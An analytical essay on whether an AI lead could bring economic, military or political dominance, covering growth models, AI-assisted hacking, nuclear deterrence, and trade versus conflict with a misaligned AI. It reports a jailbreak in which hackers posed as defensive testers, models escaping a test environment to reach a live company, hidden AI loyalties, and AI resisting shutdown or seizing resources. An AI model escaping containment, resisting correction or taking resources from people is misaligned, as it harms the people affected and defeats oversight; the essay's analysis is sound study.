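*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, studies when an early lead in AGI lasts and when it erodes. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening by itself until nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance. The term describes only income, so a country can have this advantage and be unable or unwilling to use it to coerce anyone.

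Sytsma models two blocs. The leader may be ahead in the quality of its AI, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in hardware. Leads in quality and in use tend to fade as the follower catches up, but each also feeds the other, because companies learn from using AI and better AI attracts more use. If hardware is plentiful and investment moves quickly, the two leads will grow together when

learning × adoption > fading of quality lead × fading of use lead

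Learning is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and adoption is how strongly better AI increases use. In one of Sytsma's examples, both are weak, at 0.05 and 0.1, and both leads fade at a rate of 0.25 a year. Learning times adoption is 0.005, which is less than the product of the two fade rates, 0.0625, so the leader loses its advantage. In another example, learning and adoption are both 0.9 and the leads fade at 0.2 a year. The first product is now 0.81 and the second is 0.04, so the gap widens even though the follower is copying quite fast.

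A lead can reinforce itself in two other ways. Better AI may speed up AI research so much that the quality lead grows without help from customers. Or the leader may spend its extra income on chips and data centres faster than the follower can, so a shortage of hardware protects the leader.

Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different assumptions. In about 20 percent of runs, the two blocs converged. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, with the share depending on how long the leader's head start lasted and how fast investment responded. In the remaining runs, the gap widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

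These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions, so they are not probabilities. AI research that feeds itself was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, but his assumptions had already put it in most runs. He drew the yearly rate at which a quality lead grows or fades by itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five-eighths of runs. A more sceptical economist could choose a range from −0.30 to 0.10 and get far fewer hundredfold gaps from the same equations. The model is more useful for showing what a lasting lead requires than for estimating how likely one is.

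Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower resists once the leader's income is five times its own. A strong package of measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases where research did not feed itself, but in only 12 percent of cases where it did. Weak measures taken early often worked better than strong ones taken late. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the typical time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years when research feeds itself and 14.5 years when it does not.

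The model contains no alliances and no trade in goods between the blocs, so it can't show whether a group of followers would act in time. The old coalitions usually formed after an army had crossed a border. A fivefold income gap is a much vaguer signal, and the followers might spend years arguing about whether it was temporary.

### Signs of divergence so far

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In January 2026 the White House published a paper on whether AI would cause a second one. It collected forecasts, most covering about ten years, that AI will add from around 1 percent to 45 percent to output.

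Even the highest of these is far too small for Davidson's argument. If AI made American output 45 percent larger and left other countries' output unchanged, the American share of the world economy would rise from 25 to about 33 percent. The paper also cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that growth could reach 45 percent *a year* if AI could do every human task. At that rate, the United States would pass half of world output in three years if no other country grew. Outgrowing the world therefore depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, which the White House economists did not analyze.

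Figures from 2024 and 2025 show a wide American lead in private AI investment, which in 2024 came to $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, though the Chinese government also spends heavily. The United States also had about 74 percent of the AI computing capacity in a dataset that covered perhaps a fifth of the world's total.

The lead in results was much narrower. Seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and the furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by 11 months. Use of AI had spread further. Americans accounted for only 19 percent of visits to ChatGPT, and middle-income countries for half of all use of generative AI. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because they lack electricity. They may already have begun to diverge from the rest, for reasons that have little to do with who owns the best model.

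Energy and materials limit the leader too. The White House cites a forecast that data centres will use 7 to 12 percent of American electricity by 2028, up from 4 percent in 2023. By 2030 they may need more than a tenth of today's world supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and nearly all gallium comes from China. A country whose output doubled every year would need new power stations and mines at a similar pace, and many of the mines would be in other countries. Davidson guesses that soon after AGI, the stock of factories and machines would take about a year to double. Even growth that fast would give other countries some time to react.

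In the longer run, a leader might escape these limits by going into space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. Davidson argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the rest. This is very speculative, and a trading power that did it would be starting to take territory.

### Countries with little to withhold

A country can lose influence long before anyone produces half of the world's output. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht worries that the 193 countries with no frontier AI developer would lose bargaining power, even though he expects many of them to keep growing and to be healthier and richer than they are today. Japanese machines and Milanese suits would still sell, but the proceeds would buy a shrinking share of a much larger world economy.

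In the growth example, the follower's economy starts at half the size of the leader's, so a threat to stop buying from the leader would hurt it badly. By year 9.9 the follower's economy is a hundredth of the size of the leader's, and the same threat protects the follower about as little as it would protect Denmark today.

Leicht thinks governments that fear being cut off from American AI will be most tempted to protect their own second-best AI from foreign competition, which would make things worse. Local companies that had to use it would become less competitive and need protection too. South Korea and Taiwan once sheltered their industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, and ageing European countries probably would not be. He advises these countries to offer sites and electricity for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. The United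 States would then have a reason not to break the deal, because it would lose computing power that it had already paid for.

This is bandwagoning, and Leicht admits that it means accepting deep dependence. His case is strong for work where whoever has a slightly better model wins everything, such as financial trading. It is weaker for most office work, where being a year behind matters little as long as a year's lag remains a small gap in capability.

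His better suggestion is to hold something the leader can't do without. Besides Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips, he lists South Korea's advanced memory and the skilled manufacturers of Germany, Italy and Japan, who could build what AI designs. These countries could trade what they supply for access, as Leicht recommends, or withhold it to slow the leader down, which is roughly what Sytsma's strongest package requires. The two uses conflict. The Dutch would have the most effect by withholding their machines early, while the gap was small. But that is also when they would give up the most trade for a danger that might never come, and when the leader would have the most time to learn to build its own machines.

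## Can AI threaten governments at home, as an army does?

A country that falls behind in growth or loses access to the best AI still has its own government. European states formed coalitions against land powers because an army could overthrow their governments. If AI lets its owner overthrow or paralyse a government without invading, other great powers have about as much reason to unite against an AI leader as European states had against Napoleon.

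Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI will be able to threaten governments at home as an army does. He uses the 1991 Gulf War as his example. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with a lead of 20 or 30 years in military technology destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then give as great a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq.

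*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and divides it into steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader uses its lead to develop new weapons and the factories to make them. It then disarms its rivals with little loss to itself and stops them from building comparable AI. The leader would now have a decisive strategic advantage and could keep imposing its will on everyone else.

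Any of these steps could fail, and the doctrine assumes that people stay in control of the AI. But a state that completed them would have more reach into other countries than Napoleon had. The most plausible ways to get that reach are hacking, codebreaking, persuasion and autonomous weapons, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Hacking

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers told the model it was carrying out defensive security tests and left 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to it. The model looked for weak points, broke in, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data.

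The hacking campaign got into only a few of its thirty targets. The model sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work, and most of the hackers' tools were ordinary open-source software. The campaign was new mainly in how much so few people attempted at once.

Models have improved quickly since then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that in 18 months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it, though none finished. In July, British and American evaluators tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. With their safeguards switched off, the strongest closed models broke in fully in six or seven attempts out of ten, compared with one in ten for the open-weight Kimi K3 on the same attack.

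The British centre put the cost of a full attempt in its own test at about £65. At that price, attacking thirty organisations ten times each would cost £19,500.

These simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run ministry. Woodward and Rogoyski note that real AI campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software, and that current models tend to make a lot of noise, which helps defenders spot them. But in July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had reduced the safeguards and set up the test. The incident still shows that models can break into a real technology company without being asked to.

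There is good evidence that hacking can paralyse parts of a government, but very little that it can replace one. In April 2022 a criminal gang called Conti attacked Costa Rica's government, crippling the finance ministry's computers and disrupting tax collection and customs for weeks. The president declared a national emergency. Conti said it wanted to overthrow the government, but the government refused to pay the ransom and stayed in power. A state with frontier models could probably do much more damage than Conti, and could attack banks and power grids in the same week.

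In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate that an AI system might be so good at finding security flaws that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", meaning one that leaves the victim unable to hack back. He presented this as a risk to plan for, not a prediction. He added that militaries have usually gained more from adopting a technology well than from having it first, so the country with the best laboratory may not have the most dangerous army.

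### Codebreaking

Encryption keeps messages secret as they cross the internet. Digital signatures, which rely on similar mathematics, let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. A state that could break encryption could read other governments' messages, and one that could forge signatures could send those governments its own software disguised as a routine update, which their computers would install.

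Suppose a frontier model found a mathematical flaw in the encryption that most of the internet uses, and its developer told only the American government. The United States would then know about a weakness in the defences of France and India that those countries did not know about.

American officials have had this kind of advantage before, without AI. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The two agencies rigged many of the machines so that they could read the customers' messages.

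An AI leader couldn't count on keeping a mathematical flaw in current cryptography to itself for long, because a rival whose models were nearly as good, perhaps in China, could probably find it too. Mathematicians have also designed newer public standards to resist quantum computers, and if the flaw didn't affect those, any government could adopt them without asking permission. But replacing the cryptography in every ministry, bank and satellite takes years, and a spy agency that had stored old messages could still use the flaw to decrypt them afterwards.

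Newer encryption schemes can fail too. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke SIKE, a candidate for a quantum-resistant encryption standard that experts had studied for years. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core, and they published it before SIKE could become a standard. If an AI leader's model had found the attack first, and the leader had kept it secret until other governments were using SIKE, the leader could have used it to decrypt their communications.

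### Persuasion

A country that leads in AI might not need to break into anything if it could persuade another country's voters to choose the government it wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

A foreign government that used a chatbot to persuade people would usually have to hide the effort, and a chatbot that argued too forcefully would expose it.

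Even a small effect could reverse a close election. If one voter in a hundred switched from one candidate to the other, the margin between them would change by 2 points. But changing someone's vote is probably harder than getting them to donate money. The leader would also need most of the electorate to use its chatbot and to bring up politics with it.

Local politicians can campaign openly, so a foreign AI leader's best option may be to lend its strongest model to a friendly local party, much as the East India Company backed Mir Jafar. The other parties could respond with models of their own, unless the AI leader had refused to sell to them.

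In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted. He expects it to produce more distrust and division, which would make it harder for governments to get people to act together. That would weaken a rival, but the attacker couldn't control the result. A divided country might well elect someone more hostile to the AI leader than its previous government was.

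### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets on their own. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia and used them to damage nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine needed human pilots for this, but a similar attack with autonomous drones might work at a hundred sites at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), worry that such weapons could knock out command centres and nuclear forces so quickly that the victim could not strike back.

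In ordinary warfare, drones have helped both attackers and defenders. Fearon notes that they helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow the Russian advance. He guesses that defenders will gain more once several states have advanced AI. Attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, and better sensors and aim make that more dangerous. An attacker who got the technology first could still win a war before the other side caught up, but it would also need factories, trained units and thousands of decisions about how to use the new weapons.

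A leader that landed a million armed robots on a foreign coast would be a land power, and everyone would see it as one. A country would find it harder to react to weapons it had bought itself. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson and two colleagues on AI-enabled coups, in which a leader gives an AI workforce a hidden loyalty to himself. Davidson and his colleagues are mainly concerned with coups at home, but a government that buys its police drones from a foreign AI leader runs a similar risk. If the drones obeyed the supplier in a crisis, the supplier would have an army inside the country without having invaded it. There is no evidence that anyone has sold such a system, but buyers would have trouble ruling out a hidden loyalty, since nobody can yet reliably detect one from a model's parameters.

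### Nuclear retaliation

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the Gulf War is weak evidence of what a technological lead can do to Russia or China. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.

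North Korea is the best example. Sam Winter-Levy, who has written about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, estimated in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the combined American and South Korean economies are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. That is ten times the gap Sytsma used to mark a decisive economic advantage, but the two countries have not been able to disarm North Korea or replace its ruler.

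To escape this limit, an AI leader would have to defeat its rival's second strike, the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani write that the leader could try to destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the rival's commanders off from their forces, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is huge and noisy. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. AI could look for submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could play submarine recordings underwater to create false targets. Missiles on trucks are easier to find, since AI is good at searching satellite images. China could still hide them under netting, drive them faster and build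 decoys, none of which requires good AI.

Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system to launch its missiles automatically in that situation. Winter-Levy mentions an American missile defence plan that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo, which Russia is developing, or a bomb hidden in a shipping container.

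Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrents. In his account, better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched. Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) also argues that a large AI lead could undermine deterrence. His *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues, more cautiously than Aschenbrenner, that a leader with good missile defence can tolerate an imperfect first strike, because the defence only has to stop the missiles that the strike missed.

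A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the rival has n launchers with one warhead each. If m is the chance that the first strike misses a given launcher, and k is the chance that missile defence fails to stop its warhead, then

chance that no warhead gets through = (1 − m × k)ⁿ

For 100 launchers, the results are:

| First strike misses a launcher | Defence fails to stop a warhead | No warhead gets through |
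|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% (no defence) | 37% |
| 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 5% (rival adds decoys) | 10% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 99% |

An attacker that destroys 99 percent of launchers still has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one city. Adding a defence that stops nine warheads in ten cuts that chance to 10 percent, so Pimpale is right that the attack and the defence work well together. But if cheap decoys raise the share of missed launchers from 1 percent to 5 percent, the risk rises to 39 percent even with the defence.

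The formula also assumes that each launcher's chance of surviving is independent of the others', but one new kind of decoy might fool the sensors everywhere at once. A single missed submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. The leader also couldn't measure m and k, because it can't rehearse a surprise attack on all of China's nuclear forces. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon would believe it and risk the country on it.

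According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the leader in AI must reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This requires many difficult technical conditions to hold at once, and Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming paper, considers it unlikely even if only one country had powerful AI. But how much harm is unacceptable is a political judgement. Many academics think that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless, while American nuclear planners have long thought that losing two cities is significantly different from losing twenty. A ruler willing to lose two would need fewer of the conditions to hold.

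The best reason to worry is the speed of AI progress. Winter-Levy compares how fast it turns into a military advantage with how fast rivals can adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. A very rapid advance in AI could leave a rival further behind than that, and the rival might not notice. Satellites would show that the leader was filling the ocean with sensors, but not that it had become much better at analysing the data it already collected.

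Fearon's argument is weakest here, because it relies on rivals having time to respond. He also concedes that he has no answer to AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons. Still, his conclusion that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike dependable is more convincing on present evidence. Aschenbrenner lists many things that superintelligence might do, but his case depends on nearly all of them working the first time.

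Other governments may still be frightened before they are in danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. Even a baseless fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis. Horowitz (2026) adds that nuclear states seem more likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are less confident in their second-strike capability. A frightened government might also try to sabotage the leader's AI projects preemptively, or demand promises of restraint.

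The only past example of such a lead is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when the United States could have done more harm to distant countries than any earlier navy could. The Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb, but the other great powers didn't unite against the United States. Western European countries instead formed an alliance with it, because the Soviet army was much closer and they trusted American intentions more.

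### What an army can do

A land power could occupy another great power, as Napoleon's army did when it took Berlin in 1806 and stayed in Prussia for two years. AI can't hold a bridge or guard a ministry without robots or soldiers on the spot. Hackers can lock a ministry's staff out of their files, but the staff can still come to work and use paper. The break-in also tends to end once someone finds and fixes the flaw, whereas an occupation lasts until the occupier leaves or is driven out.

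Napoleon also made Prussia pay a huge indemnity. Hackers can steal or demand a ransom, which is more like a pirate raid than a tax. The ransomware group Conti stopped Costa Rica from collecting its taxes normally, but couldn't collect them itself. The East India Company could collect taxes in Bengal because it had soldiers, clerks and the cooperation of landlords. An AI leader can more easily get a steady income from foreigners by charging them to use its AI.

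In 1808 French agents intercepted a letter in which Prussia's chief minister, Baron vom Stein, hoped for uprisings against Napoleon. Napoleon published it, and within three months Stein was out of office. A country that led in AI and could break encryption might find many such letters. But the letter forced Stein out only because French troops were still in Prussia and the king was afraid to refuse Napoleon. Without an army, the leading country could embarrass or blackmail an official, but it would still need local allies to replace him.

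AI could come to threaten governments at home, as an army does, if it did most of the work of government. A state whose tax office, police and courts ran on a foreign supplier's models would, in effect, have foreign officials, and the supplier could change their instructions without replacing any staff. For now, governments use AI mostly to help people who could manage without it, so the danger is not immediate, but it is a reason for governments to be careful about what they buy over the next few years.

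AI's clearest advantage over an army is that distance does not weaken it. Armies get weaker as they move away from their supplies, which is why Prussia feared France more than Portugal did for much of the period, and why water protected Britain's neighbours. A £65 attack costs the same against Lisbon as against Auckland. An AI leader can therefore reach every country with computers, and what Mearsheimer calls the stopping power of water gives them little protection. A country's exposure depends instead on how much it relies on networks. Estonia, which puts almost all its public services online, would be in more danger than a poorer country that keeps its land records on paper.

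### Is there a cheap defence?

Coastal guns let weak states resist strong navies at low cost. The nearest equivalent against hacking is for defenders to attack their own networks. A hospital could pay £65 to have a model attack its network, then fix the weaknesses the model found before anyone else attacked. It could also keep paper records, separate its most important machines from the internet and install updates promptly. These steps would have stopped many of the break-ins so far.

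Fixing flaws takes more effort than finding them, however. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If a model can find a new way into a hospital's network every month, and the hospital needs three months to close each one, about three will usually be open at any time, however often the hospital tests itself. The best model for the tests may also belong to the AI leader, so a government could depend for its defence on the power it fears, which could withhold the model in a crisis.

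The Existential Risks Observatory stresses the familiar problem that an attacker has to succeed only once, so a defender has to protect everything. This is serious for a bank or a power grid, but nuclear deterrence reverses it. Only a few weapons need to survive, so the attacker has to find every one. This is why netting and decoys can frustrate such an expensive attack, and why a nuclear arsenal is the closest thing a great power has to a fort against AI.

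A nuclear arsenal can rule out conquest fairly cheaply, but it still leaves a state exposed to accidents and a great deal of harassment. Winter-Levy points out that some ways of protecting an arsenal, such as driving missile trucks faster or letting junior officers launch without orders, make accidents more likely. An arsenal also wouldn't stop hackers from shutting down a tax office, since few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over that.

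Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan rely on American ones, which would be little help if the AI leader they feared was the United States. They would then have to trust Washington, look for protection elsewhere or build their own bombs. Most other countries have nothing that would deter an AI leader with a modern army from using it against them, so the Gulf War remains a fair warning to them.

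## Does it matter whether the leader is a state, a company or an AI system?

The five tests give very different results for a state, a company and an AI system. Only a state already has a modern army to combine with its AI, though companies own most of the best models. The leader could also be an AI system that pursues its own aims and takes orders from nobody.

### A state

A state does worst on the test of reach, because anything its AI could do to a foreign government would add to what its troops, missiles and spies can already do. Its results on the other tests depend on which state it is, and other governments can judge those from decades of watching it.

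China claims Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, and it has fought border wars with India and Vietnam, so several neighbours already believe that it wants what they hold. It also has land borders with 14 countries, while the United States has borders with two. If the United States leads in AI, Japan still has a more worrying power close by and a reason to stay friends with the leader. If China leads, the leader is the power close by. The same AI could therefore resemble sea power in American hands and land power in Chinese ones, at least from Tokyo. (From Havana it might look the other way round.)

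China does better at sharing the gains from AI and leaving others easy ways to resist. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. They sell these models at prices meant to undercut American competitors and also publish the weights openly, so Beijing could not easily cut customers off.

### A company

On paper, a company resembles a sea power more than a land power by nearly every test. It has no army, it wants customers, and its customers gain from buying. It is also easy to resist, since its offices and data centres stand on the territory of governments that can tax, raid or nationalise them. The East India Company escaped close control for a long time partly because its army was months away from London by ship. Great powers would hardly need an alliance to deal with a company unless its home government protected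 it.

But a home government can also use what the company makes. The order of June 2026 showed that Washington could stop a company from serving foreigners, and the government can also buy the company's models. Patell and Guest point out that in 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They add that foreign rivals may believe companies have close links to their home government even where few exist.

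Their evidence is a 2025 dissertation by Xiao, who studied what Chinese military researchers wrote about Google DeepMind after its AlphaGo program surpassed the best human players of the board game Go. The researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power, even though DeepMind was a London laboratory that Google had bought and AlphaGo could only play Go.

American analysts see Chinese companies in much the same way. *Red Lines* says the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Some evidence supports this. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou found that nearly three-quarters of 338 suppliers of AI to China's military reported no state ownership. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement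 documents, published over six months, for tools based on the models of DeepSeek, a private company. That is a small number on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, but the count includes only what the military was willing to publish.

The United States and China are both right that private companies supply the other's armed forces, but a company can supply a government without obeying it. Chinese local governments often steer AI companies with minority stakes and subsidies instead of orders, and the American government blacklisted Anthropic because it refused some military uses of its models. That dispute shouldn't reassure China much, since the American government might win it or find another company that doesn't object. Other states will therefore judge a leading company mostly by its home government's record rather than by its own behaviour.

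### Selling or hoarding

A company could become dangerous by itself if it got so far ahead that it could ignore its own government. People who study AI have argued for years about whether a company could get that far ahead by selling products.

One side thinks that a company would do better to hoard its discoveries, use them to make more discoveries, and live on investors' money. DeepMind's parent company covered its losses for years. A hoarder would also benefit from everyone else's discoveries, because a single company can keep its secrets much more easily than the rest of the world can. Its rivals would need something close to a global embargo to stop their discoveries from leaking to it.

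The other side replies that a hoarder runs short of money. Suppose a company sells nothing, and its investors give it a fixed yearly budget equal to 10 percent of the world's current spending on AI. If world spending triples every year, that budget falls to 3.3 percent of the total after one year and 1.1 percent after two. Competitors that sell their technology can reinvest the proceeds and keep up. And if the hoarder's technology made it far more productive than its competitors, it could grow faster by selling the results.

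The second argument seems stronger for a company on its own. Investors would not fund anything close to Anthropic's current computing commitments without the prospect of enormous sales. But a company can sell its products without revealing its methods, as Google does with its search engine, so it might earn the money and keep most of the secrecy. It would still have to deal with governments. If it were visibly taking over the world economy, it would face taxes, imitation or nationalisation long before it finished, and good products would not protect it.

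A government avoids the hoarder's problem because it can tax the whole economy, including the companies that sell AI, and spend the money on a secret project. If the tax brings in 10 percent of what the world spends on AI, the project's share stays at 10 percent however fast spending grows. Hoarding is therefore a much more plausible route to dominance for a large state, or a company backed by one, than for a company alone.

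### An AI system with its own aims

AI researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals that people did not want it to have. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe how this could lead to conflict. A company that owns a misaligned system will want to switch it off or retrain it. A capable system has a reason to prevent that, because either would keep it from reaching its goal. Salib and Goldstein cite a survey in which AI researchers estimated, on average, a chance of about 19 percent that people will lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similar.

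Such a system could have all the reach that AI might give a state. It would lack a state's army, but might build or take over robots later. Its aims would be harder to judge than any government's, since it has no past conduct to go by and may behave well only while people can still stop it. It might not want territory for its own sake, but almost any goal would require electricity and computer chips, which people own. The case for tolerating it therefore depends heavily on the third test, shared gain.

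Sea powers shared their gains partly because they needed other people. The British navy got much of its timber, tar and hemp from the Baltic. British merchants needed foreign ports and customers, and Britain could not run its colonies without local clerks and soldiers. Britain would have harmed itself by ruining its trading partners. An AI system that needed people this much might treat them tolerably well even if it did not care about them.

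### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein start with a simple game between people and an AI system under today's law, where the AI owns nothing and can't make a binding contract. The numbers are each side's payoffs.

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | AI 3,000, people 3,000 | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, people 0 | AI 1,000, people 1,000 |

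Whether or not the people attack, the AI does better by attacking. If they don't attack, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if they do, it gets 1,000 instead of 0. The people face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. A promise not to attack wouldn't help, because no court could enforce it against the winner.

A court can enforce small bargains, though. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side. The two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

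This works only if the AI expects the trade to last. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI that values future gains less would generally just need more exchanges, but more exchanges may not be enough. Suppose each exchange has a one in 1,000 chance of being the last, perhaps because people no longer have anything to offer. The AI can then expect 1,000 exchanges on average, worth 3,000 in total, and it should attack. If the attack has only an even chance of success, it is worth about 2,500, and the AI should keep trading. This peace therefore depends heavily on people's ability to fight back.

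Fear could also lead to conflict even when trade is worth more than victory, because each side still does best to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and hope that legal rights would show each side that the other meant to cooperate.

They support the argument with evidence about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A review of research on trade and war found that about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. But neither side in any of these cases could easily take everything the other had and then do without the other.

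### Being worse at everything

Grace (2023) examined the common argument that a superior AI wouldn't trade with people because "we don't trade with ants". Ants could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops or carry glue into cracks that people can't reach. She guessed that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of food a day, which is less than a human cleaner costs. People don't hire ants because nobody can explain the job or the pay to them, whereas an AI system could explain both to a person.

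She is right that weakness alone doesn't make a trading partner useless. But ants can do things that people can't, and she concedes that there may eventually be nothing people can do that an AI can't.

Even then, the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage gives a reason to trade. Suppose that in an hour on its chips, an AI can either make 10 discoveries or guide robots that repair 20 of its servers. In an hour, a technician can repair one server or make a hundredth of a discovery. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up half a discovery for each repair, while the technician gives up only a hundredth of one.

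If 20 servers break, the AI gives up 10 discoveries by repairing them itself. If it instead pays technicians a tenth of a discovery per repair, it gives up 2. The technicians get 2 discoveries for 20 hours of work, and could have made only 0.2 on their own in that time. Both sides gain, and the AI would gain more from hiring people if its research improved faster than its repairs.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the theory doesn't show whether the pay is enough to live on. In the example, any price between 0.01 and 0.5 of a discovery leaves both sides better off than not trading. But if a technician needs 0.2 an hour to buy food and competition for jobs has driven the price down to 0.1, the technician can't survive on it.

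### When taking pays better

The example also assumes that the AI leaves the technicians' resources alone. People need farmland, electricity and materials, and the AI may have its own uses for them. Suppose the resources the technicians consume during those 20 hours could give the AI two more hours of chip time. If the AI took them and did the repairs itself, it would gain 20 discoveries from the extra time, lose 10 to the repairs, and end up 10 ahead.

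| What the AI does | Discoveries gained or lost |
|---|---|
| Repairs the servers itself | −10 |
| Hires technicians | −2 |
| Takes resources worth 2 hours of chip time | +10, minus the cost of taking them |
| Takes resources worth 0.2 hours of chip time | −8, minus the cost of taking them |

Hiring technicians saves the AI 8 discoveries compared with doing the repairs itself. It does better to take the resources when

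value of the resources > gain from trade + cost of taking them

In the third row, the resources are worth 20, so taking them is better than hiring unless the fight costs more than 12. In the fourth row, they are worth only 2, so hiring is better even if the fight costs nothing.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade stops protecting people if an AI is short of energy, because it would want to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They write that an AI short of chips would be much safer, because people don't need advanced chips to live. They also suggest that a more powerful AI might end its energy shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors, and then be limited by chips again.

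That seems too hopeful over the long run. Given a few years, an AI could turn electricity, land and metals into chip factories, and the added chips would need more electricity. The fourth row may describe the first years after such a system appears, when chips are scarce and technicians are useful. The third row may describe what comes later.

In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not leave us even the small share of sunlight that reaches the earth. He was answering people who think it would have no use for the earth because the solar system is so big. The earth receives less than half a billionth of the sun's light, so the AI would lose very little by leaving it to us. But the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's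 $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. People couldn't simply buy the sunlight with their work either, because the AI could probably produce more with it than they could.

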